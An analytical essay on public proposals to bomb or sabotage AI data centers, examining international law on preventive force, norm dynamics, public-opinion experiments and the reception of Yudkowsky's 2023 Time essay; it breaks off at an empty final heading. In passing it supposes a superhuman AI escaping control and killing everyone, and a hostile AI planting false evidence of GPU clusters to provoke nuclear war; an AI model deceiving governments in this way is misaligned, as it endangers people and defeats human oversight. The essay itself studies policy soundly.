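# Public calls to strike or sabotage AI data centers and their effect on norms about force

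## What rules restrain attacks on another country's data centers?

Since 2023, a few writers on artificial intelligence have publicly argued that governments should be ready to bomb or sabotage data centers if nothing else will stop dangerous AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects smarter-than-human AI to lead to human extinction, made this argument in Time magazine in 2023. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival powers deter one another by threatening sabotage, and in 2026 the idea appeared in a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. These writers are worried about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Their critics fear that such talk makes governments more willing to use force. To judge whether the critics are right, one needs to know what restrains governments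 now.

### The target

An AI data center is a group of buildings packed with computers that train and run AI systems. A training run is the long computation, on many chips, that produces a model. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as Seattle and cost about $32 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site now operating, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

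Developers put so many chips in one place because the chips must work in step. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) explains that training a leading model traditionally depends on keeping identical chips in near-perfect synchronization, and presents a way around the problem. Douillard's team at Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, across four regions of the United States. In tests with simulated hardware failures, training continued after whole groups of chips dropped out. That would reduce the disruption from a missile strike as well as from a power cut. But the most tightly coupled work on the largest models still needs enormous purpose-built sites, Miller (2026) reported in July in *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute Across An Entire Data Center*. Losing one site could therefore badly set back a large training run today, but may matter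 less in a few years.

Such sites are also easy to find. A rack of AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and the equipment that carries off the heat has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Owners also can't move a site quietly. Construction at Abilene takes around two years, though xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in an exceptional 122 days, and few countries have the power to spare. American AI sites may need 30 gigawatts by late 2027, which is about 5% of US generating capacity and 90% of Britain's.

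Photographs of a data center cannot show what its chips are computing. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know who is using the chips, and a single site may serve many users at once. This makes it hard for an attacker who wants to follow the law to judge whether a strike would be legal, since that depends mostly on what people are doing inside the building and what they intend.

### Kinds of attack

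A government can attack a data center openly or covertly, with a kinetic strike (bombs, missiles or drones) or a cyberattack. Sabotage means any damage or disruption to an AI project by either method. A state that strikes openly normally claims self-defense, and other governments then accept or reject the claim. Secrecy does not make an attack lawful, but it leaves other governments with no claim to judge. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen point out in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* of Articles of War, a law-of-war forum at the US Military Academy, that many lawyers think Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, amounted to a use of force, but no state has ever said so.

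Under international law, the timing of an attack matters more than its secrecy. A pre-emptive strike is meant to forestall an assault that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive strike is meant to stop a danger that may arise later. Most international lawyers accept some right to pre-emptive strikes but reject any right to preventive ones, so politicians, who use the words loosely, tend to prefer "pre-emptive".

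In a hypothetical case, two countries, Arland and Boria, are at peace. A company in Boria is training a model that Arland's government believes could become a superintelligence. Boria's armed forces have no part in the project. Arland demands a halt, but the training continues, and Arland destroys the data center with cruise missiles.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. Corn and Jensen list three exceptions: the affected state consents, the UN Security Council authorizes the action, or a state is defending itself under Article 51 against an armed attack. The ban on threats is relevant to deterrence by sabotage, because if it would be unlawful for Arland to bomb Boria, it may also be unlawful for Arland to officially warn that it will. The Charter binds states, so a private essayist who recommends the same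 bombing does not violate it.

Boria has not consented to a strike. The Security Council could authorize one, but any permanent member can veto it, including the United States and China, the two countries best able to power giant AI sites. The only remaining legal basis is self-defense.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, writes in Articles of War's *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (2025) that the negotiators of 1945 meant to rule out earlier action. Most governments and scholars now accept a right to act against an imminent attack, but they disagree about what "imminent" means. On the older view, the attack must be about to begin. In Articles of War's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), Schmitt defends a looser test, under which a state may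 strike first if its adversary has the capability to attack, the adversary has committed itself to attacking, and the last chance to mount an effective defense is about to pass. Under this test, a strike that doesn't meet all three conditions is preventive and, without the Security Council's approval, illegal.

Arland fails even the looser test because the model does not exist yet and nobody in Boria has decided to attack anyone. The disaster Arland fears may not be an attack at all, since the company could lose control of its model without any hostile government being involved. Corn and Jensen similarly concluded that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. However, they were thinking of strategic competition and did not consider a government that expects extinction.

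Schmitt allows a state to act with less certainty that an enemy will attack when waiting may be catastrophic. He thought there was a "colorable" argument for Israel's strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and another against them. *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*, published in Articles of War, defended the strikes as an answer to an imminent attack, while Marko Milanovic, quoted by Middle East Eye, called them "almost certainly illegal". But even the defenders could point to a government whose leaders had threatened Israel's destruction for decades. Arland faces no such enemy, so the size of the danger does not rescue its case.

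Some advocates of an AI ban read Article 51 more broadly. *Article XII*, a draft treaty clause from If Anyone Builds It, rests on the premise that self-defense may require "pre-emptive actions to prevent the development" of superintelligence. It would authorize a member state to sabotage or destroy AI hardware as a last resort, whether or not the host country had joined the treaty. Under the usual legal definitions, most such strikes would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. The treaty might count as advance consent from its members, but it could not supply consent for a country that stayed out, because states cannot sign away another country's rights.

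### What counts as a military target

A second body of law, the law of armed conflict, governs how states fight, regardless of which side was justified in starting. It would apply to Arland from the first missile, because one state's hostilities against another are enough to create an armed conflict. Arland's strike would therefore be illegal if it violated either body of law.

The key rule is Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. It allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, current use or intended purpose, and if destroying it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the Protocol, but lawyers treat the definition as customary law, which binds states through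 general practice.

Boria's site meets neither condition. It has no military user, and civilian objects stay protected however important they are. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* stresses that a political or economic gain cannot replace a military one. Slowing a rival's industry therefore does not count, and by the same reasoning, neither does averting a danger to humanity that is unrelated to the fighting. Arland also cannot justify an attack by saying it did not know what the chips were doing. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must presume an object is civilian, and it may not bomb a place to find out.

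Suppose instead that Boria's generals are interested in the model and may use the site later. Lawyers disagree about whether the site would then be a military objective because of its "purpose", which means its intended future use. *Dual-Purpose Objects* (Articles of War, 2026), by West Point law professors Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, reads the term broadly. It argues that a data center may qualify before any military use, and that a military contract or servers with certain capabilities can help show the intended use. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published by Just Security, holds that the site itself must serve the military now or be certain to do so, whether or not the company has a military contract. Training or updating a military system there today would count, but having trained one in the past would not.

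The narrower reading looks sounder because almost any large cluster of AI chips could run a battlefield simulation, so few AI sites would count as civilian under a test based on capability. Alcala and Nasu themselves warn against presuming that data centers are targets, and add that destroying a machine may bring no military advantage if the enemy can use others.

The United States also treats objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically as lawful military targets, with oil exports as the standard example. Most states reject this view. If AI comes to account for a large share of the American economy, an adversary could use the same argument to justify attacking American data centers.

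If Boria's air force rents part of the building to run its targeting software, the whole building becomes a military objective on the majority view, however small the military share. Each building on a campus must be judged separately, and large AI sites are often campuses. Arland must still follow the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States and Israel do not count damage to civilian servers inside the building as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, and on its approach Arland would also have to ask whether a cyber operation, or a strike on one part of the site, would be enough. Both approaches count foreseeable injury or death from lost services, such as a hospital system that goes down, but not inconvenience, such as a few days without online banking.

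Much of this commentary dates from after March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Moffett and Travers, in Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), judged the strikes likely war crimes. The Just Security lawyers declined to judge because outsiders did not know whether any military was using the sites. Missing facts explain this split as much as legal theory does, and it would probably recur after any strike on a commercial cloud. SMEX, a digital rights group, would avoid the problem by treating no data center as a lawful target, though it concedes that this position depends on governments and companies taking precautions.

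### Sabotage by cyber means

If Arland had corrupted the training data instead of firing missiles, the law would restrain it far less. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to force, and they find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. Poisoning the data may still breach the rule of non-intervention, which bars one state from coercing another in matters the other has the right to decide. Some governments would also call it a violation of sovereignty, though Lawfare reports that Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule. Malware that wrecked the cooling system and burned out the chips would come much closer to force, and some states now hold that a cyber operation with nationwide economic effects can be an armed attack. If Boria took that view, it could claim a right to respond with missiles.

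In 2015 governments at the United Nations also agreed on eleven voluntary norms, or shared expectations, for how states should act in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not knowingly use cyber means to damage another country's critical infrastructure contrary to their obligations under international law. Boria could declare its AI sites critical, since each state decides what it puts in that category. But whether an attack breaches those obligations depends on the same disputed law, and a breach of the norm alone carries no legal penalty. Another round of UN talks ended in July 2025 with little added, and the commentary in WiredGov's *UN Norms* still treats the 2015 list as the most progress governments have made.

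### Room for reinterpretation

Arland's missile strike is thus illegal on almost any current reading, but the rules do not clearly cover quiet sabotage. Readings can change. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration announced that it would adapt the idea of an imminent threat to cover terrorists who strike without warning. Schmitt published his "last window of opportunity" test in a law journal in 2003, and by 2012 the US attorney general was referring to the "relevant window of opportunity to act". This sequence does not prove that the article influenced the policy, which also followed thousands of deaths. Schmitt thinks that states may reinterpret the rules in good faith when circumstances change, but he still rules out purely preventive force. The writers who want governments to be ready to strike data centers are asking for a larger change, before any comparable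 disaster has occurred.

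## How could an essay or report change when states use force?

An essay can affect the use of force only through its readers, because private writers cannot order a strike or amend the UN Charter. It might change a single government's threshold for force, meaning how grave and how certain a danger must seem before that government will attack. If the essay convinces a president that AI could kill everyone, that president may be more willing to bomb a data center, even if no other leader has changed their mind. Or the essay might help change a norm that governments share, which takes many more readers and usually much more time.

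### How a norm takes hold

The usual starting point is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and divides its life into three stages. First, advocates called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that a practice is right or wrong. If the advocates win over a critical mass of states, the norm reaches a tipping point and begins to spread quickly in a "cascade". Governments may join at this stage because they want to fit in or look legitimate, or because their leaders want to think well of themselves. Finally, the norm becomes a habit and people stop arguing about it.

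Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, had a terrible experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and came to believe that armies should treat medics and the wounded as neutrals. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the idea through the first Geneva Convention. Few people today dispute that medics deserve protection.

Norms can spread very slowly at first. Only twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls conference on women's rights, but about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The ban on land mines spread faster. Some 60 states supported it by May 1997, and 124 had signed it by December. Both norms reached a tipping point when about a third of the world's states had agreed, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens sooner. A third of the UN's 193 members today would be about 64. It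 also matters which states agree. France and Britain both made land mines, so their support counted for more than that of a country with none to give up. A norm about striking AI sites would presumably need the support of the United States or China, although the land-mine ban spread without the United States.

Advocates need an organization to speak from, and usually a government that takes up their cause. They also rename things to change how people judge them. Bombing a data center seems outrageous to readers who think of it as an office full of computers, but it looks like a fair target if they think of it as a bomb factory. Some advocates shock people deliberately. Suffragettes broke windows and chained themselves to fences to overturn the existing standard of proper behavior. An essay can likewise appall most of its readers and still influence the discussion.

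The model is weak as a forecast. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to tell in advance when one will. Their main examples are campaigns that succeeded, but many norms never tip.

### Challenging an existing norm

A norm against preventive force already exists, so advocates of strikes are challenging it as well as proposing a new one. Scholars disagree about whether a challenge always weakens a norm. McKeown, who studied the erosion of the ban on torture, thought that norms "will always lose some salience just in virtue of being publicly challenged".

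In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) quote and reject that view. They argue that the effect of a challenge depends on what the challenger disputes. Disputes over application are about whether a norm covers a given case and what it then requires. They are routine, because no drafter can foresee every situation, and they often make the norm clearer. Disputes over validity are about whether states should have the norm at all, and these tend to weaken it over time. Violations also need not weaken a norm. If the United States breaks the torture ban, they suggest, that "might even strengthen the norm", provided that the US government defends its conduct as a valid exception or other states condemn it. The warning sign is that states keep breaking the norm and others no longer call this a breach.

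The two cases are the responsibility to protect, a doctrine about shielding populations from mass atrocities, and the ban on commercial whaling. Governments argued mainly over how to apply the doctrine, and the argument strengthened it. The whaling dispute shifted to whether the ban itself was right, and the ban weakened. *International Norm Disputes*, a 2023 book, found the same pattern in six cases, including torture, privateering and the slave trade. But the cause might run partly the other way, because a government that has already given up on a rule has more reason to attack the rule itself than to argue about its scope.

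Someone who says that self-defense covers a strike on a runaway AI project is arguing about how the UN Charter's rule on force applies. The draft treaty clause from If Anyone Builds It takes this approach. To say that human survival matters more than the Charter is to challenge the validity of the rule itself. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory implies that the first kind of argument is less likely to weaken the norm.

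But a norm can survive and forbid less than it used to. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, looked at four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying, among them the bans on torture and mercenaries. They found that states had modified or replaced these norms instead of abandoning them, often by adding exceptions. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, a 2014 article on drones and the war on terror, goes further and describes preventive self-defense as "a cascading norm". If the ban on force survives with an exception for data centers, it would do little to protect the people who work in them.

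The justifications governments accept therefore matter as much as whether they approve of a particular attack. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, distinguishes a state's legal justification (the frame) from the action the state says it supports (the claim). On October 7, 2001, the United States told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defense under Article 51 (the frame) and had begun operations against al-Qaeda camps and Taliban military sites (the claim). Other governments can accept both, only one, or neither.

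Suppose Arland has destroyed Boria's data center and claims self-defense. If other governments accept both the claim and the strike, the next country that fears a rival's model can cite the case. They might instead agree that self-defense covers a last chance to stop a superintelligence, but deny that Boria was building one. They would then condemn Arland, but the exception for stopping a superintelligence would survive. Or they might reject Arland's reasoning but tolerate the strike because they dislike Boria's project. Stimmer thinks agreement on the justification makes an outcome last, so this third response should set a weaker precedent than open acceptance. Stimmer's view also implies that condemnation does not always reinforce the old rule, because critics may fault an attacker only for getting its facts wrong.

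Stimmer treats a state's silence as indecision while there are several competing interpretations. Once one interpretation is becoming dominant, she treats silence as tacit approval, because a state that disagreed would want to prevent a precedent. Governments don't have that reason to answer a private essayist, so their silence about an essay means very little.

### What a published call to strike could do

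A call to strike could have at least five effects, and it might have several at once on different readers.

An essay or report may make strikes on data centers respectable to discuss. An official who would have been embarrassed to suggest bombing a foreign company's computers can point out that a national magazine has printed the idea. The best evidence of this would be a change in critics' objections. If they first call strikes monstrous, and a few years later complain that strikes would cost too much or miss the backup site, the idea has become an ordinary policy option. Another sign would be that authors no longer feel obliged to justify raising it. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such justifications as evidence that a norm is influencing behavior. When the United States explained why it still needed land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognized the emerging ban.

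A detailed proposal can also prompt military planning, even if it doesn't change the planners' minds about whether a strike would be right. A defense official who reads it may ask whether the air force could carry it out, and a team may then work out targets, weapons and likely casualties. That work could matter in a crisis, when leaders tend to choose among options that somebody has already prepared. The evidence for this effect would be war games, budget requests or target lists that appear after publication and share the proposal's details, but many such documents stay secret for decades. Armed forces also plan for many wars that nobody intends to fight, so a plan alone would be weak evidence that a government is willing to carry it out.

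The target's government can read the proposal too. It might bury its AI sites, surround them with air defenses, spread training across more of them or prepare to retaliate. Showing that the text had this effect would require official or company documents that give the published threat as a reason. The behavior alone is ambiguous because Google DeepMind's method for training across distant regions, for example, also has ordinary engineering uses. A rival that sees defenses going up may decide to attack before they are finished, which is the logic of Schmitt's "last window of opportunity". Using the army to protect an AI site may also make the site easier to classify as a military target.

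An essay or report might also deter a rival company or government. The author cannot carry out the threat, so the rival must believe that some government would, and that belief depends on conditions that a text alone cannot create. Evidence of deterrence would be a company or government that slowed a project it could have continued, or opened it to inspection, along with records or testimony showing that it feared an attack. The absence of a superintelligence would not prove deterrence, since developers also run short of chips, money, electricity and ideas.

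The call may also provoke a rejection that reinforces the rule. Governments might declare that bombing a civilian AI site is illegal, write this into their military manuals or pledge not to carry out such attacks. Opinion columns attacking the call are weaker evidence that the rule has been reinforced, because the norm is made up of states' expectations. States seldom rebut essayists, so they seem more likely to respond this way after an official threatens such an attack or someone carries one out.

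### Experiments on support for force

Arguments and political cues can shift public support for force, and researchers have measured this directly. But there seems to be no published survey on whether governments should strike data centers or enforce an AI treaty by force. One of the nearest polls was conducted by Ipsos for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). In January 2026, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI, from advice to commanders to weapons that kill without human control. The questions did not cover the use of force against AI.

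A University of Maryland survey found that 74% of Americans favored a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents first judged arguments for and against. Between 74 and 81% found the arguments in favor convincing, but 60 to 64% found the arguments against convincing, so many people must have found both sides convincing. A poll about bombing data centers would probably show the same overlap, and a survey that presented only one side could mislead.

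In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 61% of American adults opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points since February and March. But opposing local construction is very different from supporting a missile strike. A Gallup result is more suggestive. Only 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but 53% did when Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first. Talk of a rival's progress can evidently raise support for building a weapon, though it may not raise support for using one.

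The closest evidence on the use of force comes from research on nuclear weapons, whose use many scholars had considered taboo. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) reports a survey experiment that asked Americans to consider how to destroy an al-Qaeda weapons lab and varied the odds that nuclear and conventional weapons would succeed. Respondents showed only a weak aversion to nuclear use and cared mostly about which weapon would work. If opinion about data centers follows the same pattern, an essay could raise support for a strike by convincing people that the danger is real and that bombing would end it, without changing their view of the law.

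Schwartz (2024) tested whether people judge other countries more harshly than their own for using nuclear weapons. In survey experiments in the United States and India, respondents read about cases such as a war with Iran or a terrorist group with a deeply buried nuclear lab. Schwartz randomly varied which country used nuclear weapons. According to his summary in Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, and support was no lower for an ally or partner than for their own government. This weakens the case for relying on foreign publics to supply the condemnation that sustains a norm. However, none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so retaliation was less of a worry than it would be in an attack on China or the United States.

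The results depend on how the question is worded. Sagan and Valentino designed a fictional war with Iran to resemble President Truman's choice in 1945, and their findings led many to believe that Americans cared little about the laws of war. Carpenter and Montgomery repeated such a survey with the most neutral question they could write, and they consider their less alarming result more accurate. UMass Amherst reports that they found Americans more willing to accept war crimes when nobody mentions the Geneva Conventions. So critics who respond to a call for bombing by pointing out that the bombing would be illegal may do some good.

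The study *Breaking Bad* (2020) comes closest to testing whether discussing an act makes it seem normal. It found that merely asking Americans for their preference about war crimes worsened their understanding of the rules. Readers of an essay on bombing data centers face a similar question. But people can misunderstand a law without wishing to break it, and a defense minister can consult lawyers about what it allows.

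The speaker also matters. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticized earlier experiments for using invented scenarios without real politics, and based theirs on statements Donald Trump made about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. *Killing Machines* (2025) reports four experiments from a 2020 national US survey. Conservatives tended to disregard the law of war more than other respondents did, and real video clips of Trump could magnify the effect. Few AI researchers have a following like his. This evidence suggests that the risk to norms would grow if a popular politician took up the idea of striking data centers.

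Outside a laboratory, people also hear opposing arguments, so *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino, 2025) tested hawkish and dovish messages against each other. According to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from CISAC, Stanford's security studies center, attitudes shifted with the arguments people read in press reports and with how conflicting information was presented. An experiment that shows people an essay without any criticism of it would probably overestimate the essay's effect.

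None of this yields a reliable rule about how the public will react. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on variations of the Iran scenario run since 2019, found "no general human approach" to nuclear weapons in war. Preferences depended heavily on context and on the person. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, 2026) surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries and found that the public does not hold categorical views for or against nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* criticizes the whole line of survey research as theoretically problematic. A strike on a data center also differs from these cases because the weapon would be conventional, and the controversy would be about a civilian target and a danger that many people do not believe in.

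### Attention and influence

A text about bombing data centers will get attention whether or not it changes anything. Many people who cite it will do so to condemn it. Even a minister who quotes it with approval may have already decided to use force and then looked for a respectable author to quote. Or the writer and the minister may both have been frightened by the same event, such as a sudden advance in AI.

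American opinion about the atomic bombings of Japan shows how hard it is to tell what changed people's minds. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that in 1945, 53.5% of Americans supported dropping both bombs and 4.5% opposed using any. By 2015, support had fallen to 28.5% and opposition had risen to 14.4%. Books, films, protests and wars all came between the two polls, and the polls don't measure which of these affected opinion.

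If a government had no plan for striking AI sites before a proposal appeared but had one soon afterward, the proposal may have influenced the plan. The case for influence is stronger if the plan copies something distinctive from the proposal, such as an unusual sequence of steps or a coined term, and stronger still if the people who wrote the plan say they got the idea there. If governments that ignored the proposal made the same plans at the same time, it probably made little difference.

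An essay could influence planners even if they never cite it, because a planner who borrows from a controversial essay has good reason not to mention it. Influence on defensive measures is even harder to trace. Since the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers, any operator in the Gulf has had good reason to reinforce its roofs, whether or not it has read anything about superintelligence.

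## What did Yudkowsky's 2023 Time essay ask for, and how was it received?

The best-known call to strike data centers was a reply to a much milder proposal. On March 29, 2023, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Time gave Eliezer Yudkowsky one day to write a response while the letter was still in the news. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) praised the signatories but said he had not joined them because the letter was "asking for too little".

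### From extinction to airstrikes

Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people with anything like current methods, the expected result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that developers were making AI more capable much faster than they were learning to control it, or even to understand what was happening inside it. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he expected the first failure with a superhuman AI to leave nobody alive to learn from it.

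Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause would be useless. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He therefore asked for an indefinite moratorium on large training runs. He wanted it to apply worldwide, because he believed an AI trained in one country could kill people in all the others, and to make no exception for governments or armed forces. If the United States went first, he argued, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. He might have exempted AI trained only to solve problems in biology, and not on text from the internet, but he would drop this exemption if it complicated matters.

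Under Yudkowsky's proposal, governments would shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. They would track every GPU sold and limit the computing power for any training run, then lower the limit as better algorithms let developers do more with less. International agreements would keep the banned work from moving abroad.

If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium. He wanted their diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

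This is a low threshold for force. The danger could hardly be graver, but an attacker would need little certainty that a particular site posed it. The cluster could still be unfinished, and nobody would have to show that it could produce a superintelligence. Yudkowsky later argued that the line has to be drawn early because nobody knows how much further AI can advance before it becomes fatal.

### Treaty enforcement or coercion?

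Yudkowsky's defenders call the airstrike a way of enforcing a treaty, which is accurate if the target country joined the ban, agreed to the penalties and then cheated. But a country that never joined has broken no promise. Yudkowsky still wrote of the moratorium "being violated" in such a case, as if it bound every state.

Some defenders compared the ban to the Biological Weapons Convention. If a country refused to sign and then openly built germ weapons, they argued, the members might well respond with force. They might, but the convention does not authorize force. It lets members complain to the UN Security Council. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer parallel, but it gives the defenders little support. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, yet the members did not go to war to enforce the treaty on them. Most treaties rely on milder penalties, such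 as sanctions or the prospect that other members will stop complying too.

The UN Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member and authorize force against a state that defies them. Yudkowsky's plan needs both the United States and China, so two of the five permanent members would already support the ban. If Russia, France and Britain agreed as well, the Council could extend the ban to countries that had never signed the agreement, and a strike on one of them could be lawful enforcement. Without such a resolution, the strike would be coercion of a country outside the agreement, however many others had joined.

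Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, offered a different defense. He argued that people in a well-run state know what the law requires and can avoid violence by obeying it. He wants the force behind an AI ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided" in the same way. A government outside the ban would know the rule and could avoid a missile strike by closing its data center.

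That is a real difference from a surprise attack. But a shopkeeper who pays protection money also knows how to avoid violence, and Yudkowsky concedes that predictable laws can be terribly unjust, such as one that makes a peasant hand over two-thirds of the harvest. Predictability lets an outsider stay safe, but only the danger itself can give them a reason to accept the rule. Yudkowsky thinks countries may make their own rules about a product that harms only its customers or their neighbors, but not about one that kills people on the other side of the planet. This is a good moral argument for anyone who shares his view of the danger, but current law rejects preventive force and doesn't recognize the argument.

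### Laughter at the White House

The essay reached the White House within a day. On March 30, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the open letter and whether the government would regulate AI. She pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had released the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" under way.

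Doocy then turned to the essay. According to the White House transcript, he said an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, was predicting that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause. "Would you agree that does not sound good?" he asked. The room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She again cited the comprehensive process. He asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, and got much the same answer. After more laughter, she thanked him "for the drama" and called on someone else, who apologized for raising "a little more serious topic," the Wall Street Journal reporter Evan Gershkovich, whom Russia had just detained.

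Nobody in the room mentioned airstrikes, so the exchange cannot show what the administration thought of them. The laughter does suggest that people in Washington did not take the prediction of extinction seriously in early 2023, even if some of it was at Doocy's delivery. If the administration shared that view, it was unlikely to use force to prevent the danger.

Headlines also led with the ban. Time's headline was "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", and Business Insider opened its story by describing a researcher who had warned about AI for over twenty years and now wanted to "shut it all down". People who only skimmed the news could easily have missed how Yudkowsky proposed to enforce the ban.

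### The charge of nuclear brinkmanship

Some of the closest readers of the strike passage already worried about AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think AI could cause human extinction. On the movement's online forum, one critic accused Yudkowsky of nuclear brinkmanship. The critic asked readers to imagine that Xi Jinping decides AI is about to kill everyone and threatens to bomb Silicon Valley's data centers unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months.

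The critic estimated an under 1% chance that the United States would comply. Americans would suspect a bluff and expect any concession to bring further demands. They might speed up their research, hoping AI could defend them against nuclear weapons, and would probably hide their data centers. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war. The ultimatum would have raised the risk of war without making AI any safer.

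The analogy is imperfect because Yudkowsky imagined an ultimatum from a coalition, not from one rival to another. A small country would have much more reason to give in to the United States and China together. But the critic had anticipated this reply, arguing that if the country that refuses to join has nuclear weapons, the coalition faces the same choice between backing down and risking nuclear war.

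The critic also doubted that a world so frightened of AI would need to threaten anyone. It could spend billions or even trillions of dollars on safety research and cut a defiant country off from chips and the internet. The risk of extinction would then be lower than it is today, which would weaken the case for risking nuclear war. The critic also objected on moral grounds that if Uganda tried to build a medical AI to cure a disease that was killing its people, outsiders could order it to stop under a treaty it had never signed, and bomb it if it refused.

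Another objection was that the attackers might be wrong. A hostile AI that wanted to start a nuclear war could plant evidence of hidden GPU clusters in Russia, much as false claims about weapons of mass destruction preceded the invasion of Iraq. Governments could also make this mistake without a hostile AI, as they did with Iraq, and under Yudkowsky's proposal an intelligence report could be enough to set off an attack.

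Much of the argument was about a number. One commenter thought that a huge increase in the risk of nuclear war might be worth accepting if AI was more than 99% likely to kill everyone, but that the plan was "absolutely insane" if the chance was below 20%, as the commenter believed. However, the chance of extinction is not quite the right number. What matters is how much a strike would reduce it. Let *e* be that reduction, *n* the increase in the chance of nuclear war, and *L* the number of times worse extinction would be than nuclear war. Judged only by its expected consequences, the strike is worthwhile if

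*L* × *e* > *n*.

If extinction is ten times worse than nuclear war and the strike adds five percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, it must cut the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. A strike could easily do that if it destroyed the world's last dangerous project, but it would accomplish almost nothing if dozens of others were still training models.

Yudkowsky says much the same in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wrote that if governments shut down 5% of AI research, they would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people. By his reasoning, an airstrike makes sense only to protect a ban that already holds almost everywhere. His argument does not support a government bombing a rival's data center while its own companies keep training. An official could still quote the line about airstrikes and leave out the ban.

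Other forum members worried more about credibility than war. Some expected the article to alienate people who might have supported milder rules, while others thought an extreme demand could make moderate ones look reasonable. One member tested this by sending the article to four friends outside the field. The first had trouble seeing why an AI would want to kill everyone but favored slowing development drastically. Another found the article overwrought but still wanted safeguards. Four friends are too few to generalize from, but these two responded more to the warning than to the talk of an airstrike.

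### What the industry disputed

Some accelerationists, who want faster AI development, said Yudkowsky had called for "bombing datacenters" or even "nuking" them. More careful critics in the industry challenged his premise. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, considered his later book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. They complained that it lacked the evidence its title had led them to expect.

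Critics who reject airstrikes only because they doubt that AI will kill everyone have not defended the norm against preventive force, because their objection leaves open whether they would support a strike if they came to believe in the danger. It still makes sense for them to question the danger first, since without it there is no need to discuss airstrikes.

### Yudkowsky's clarifications

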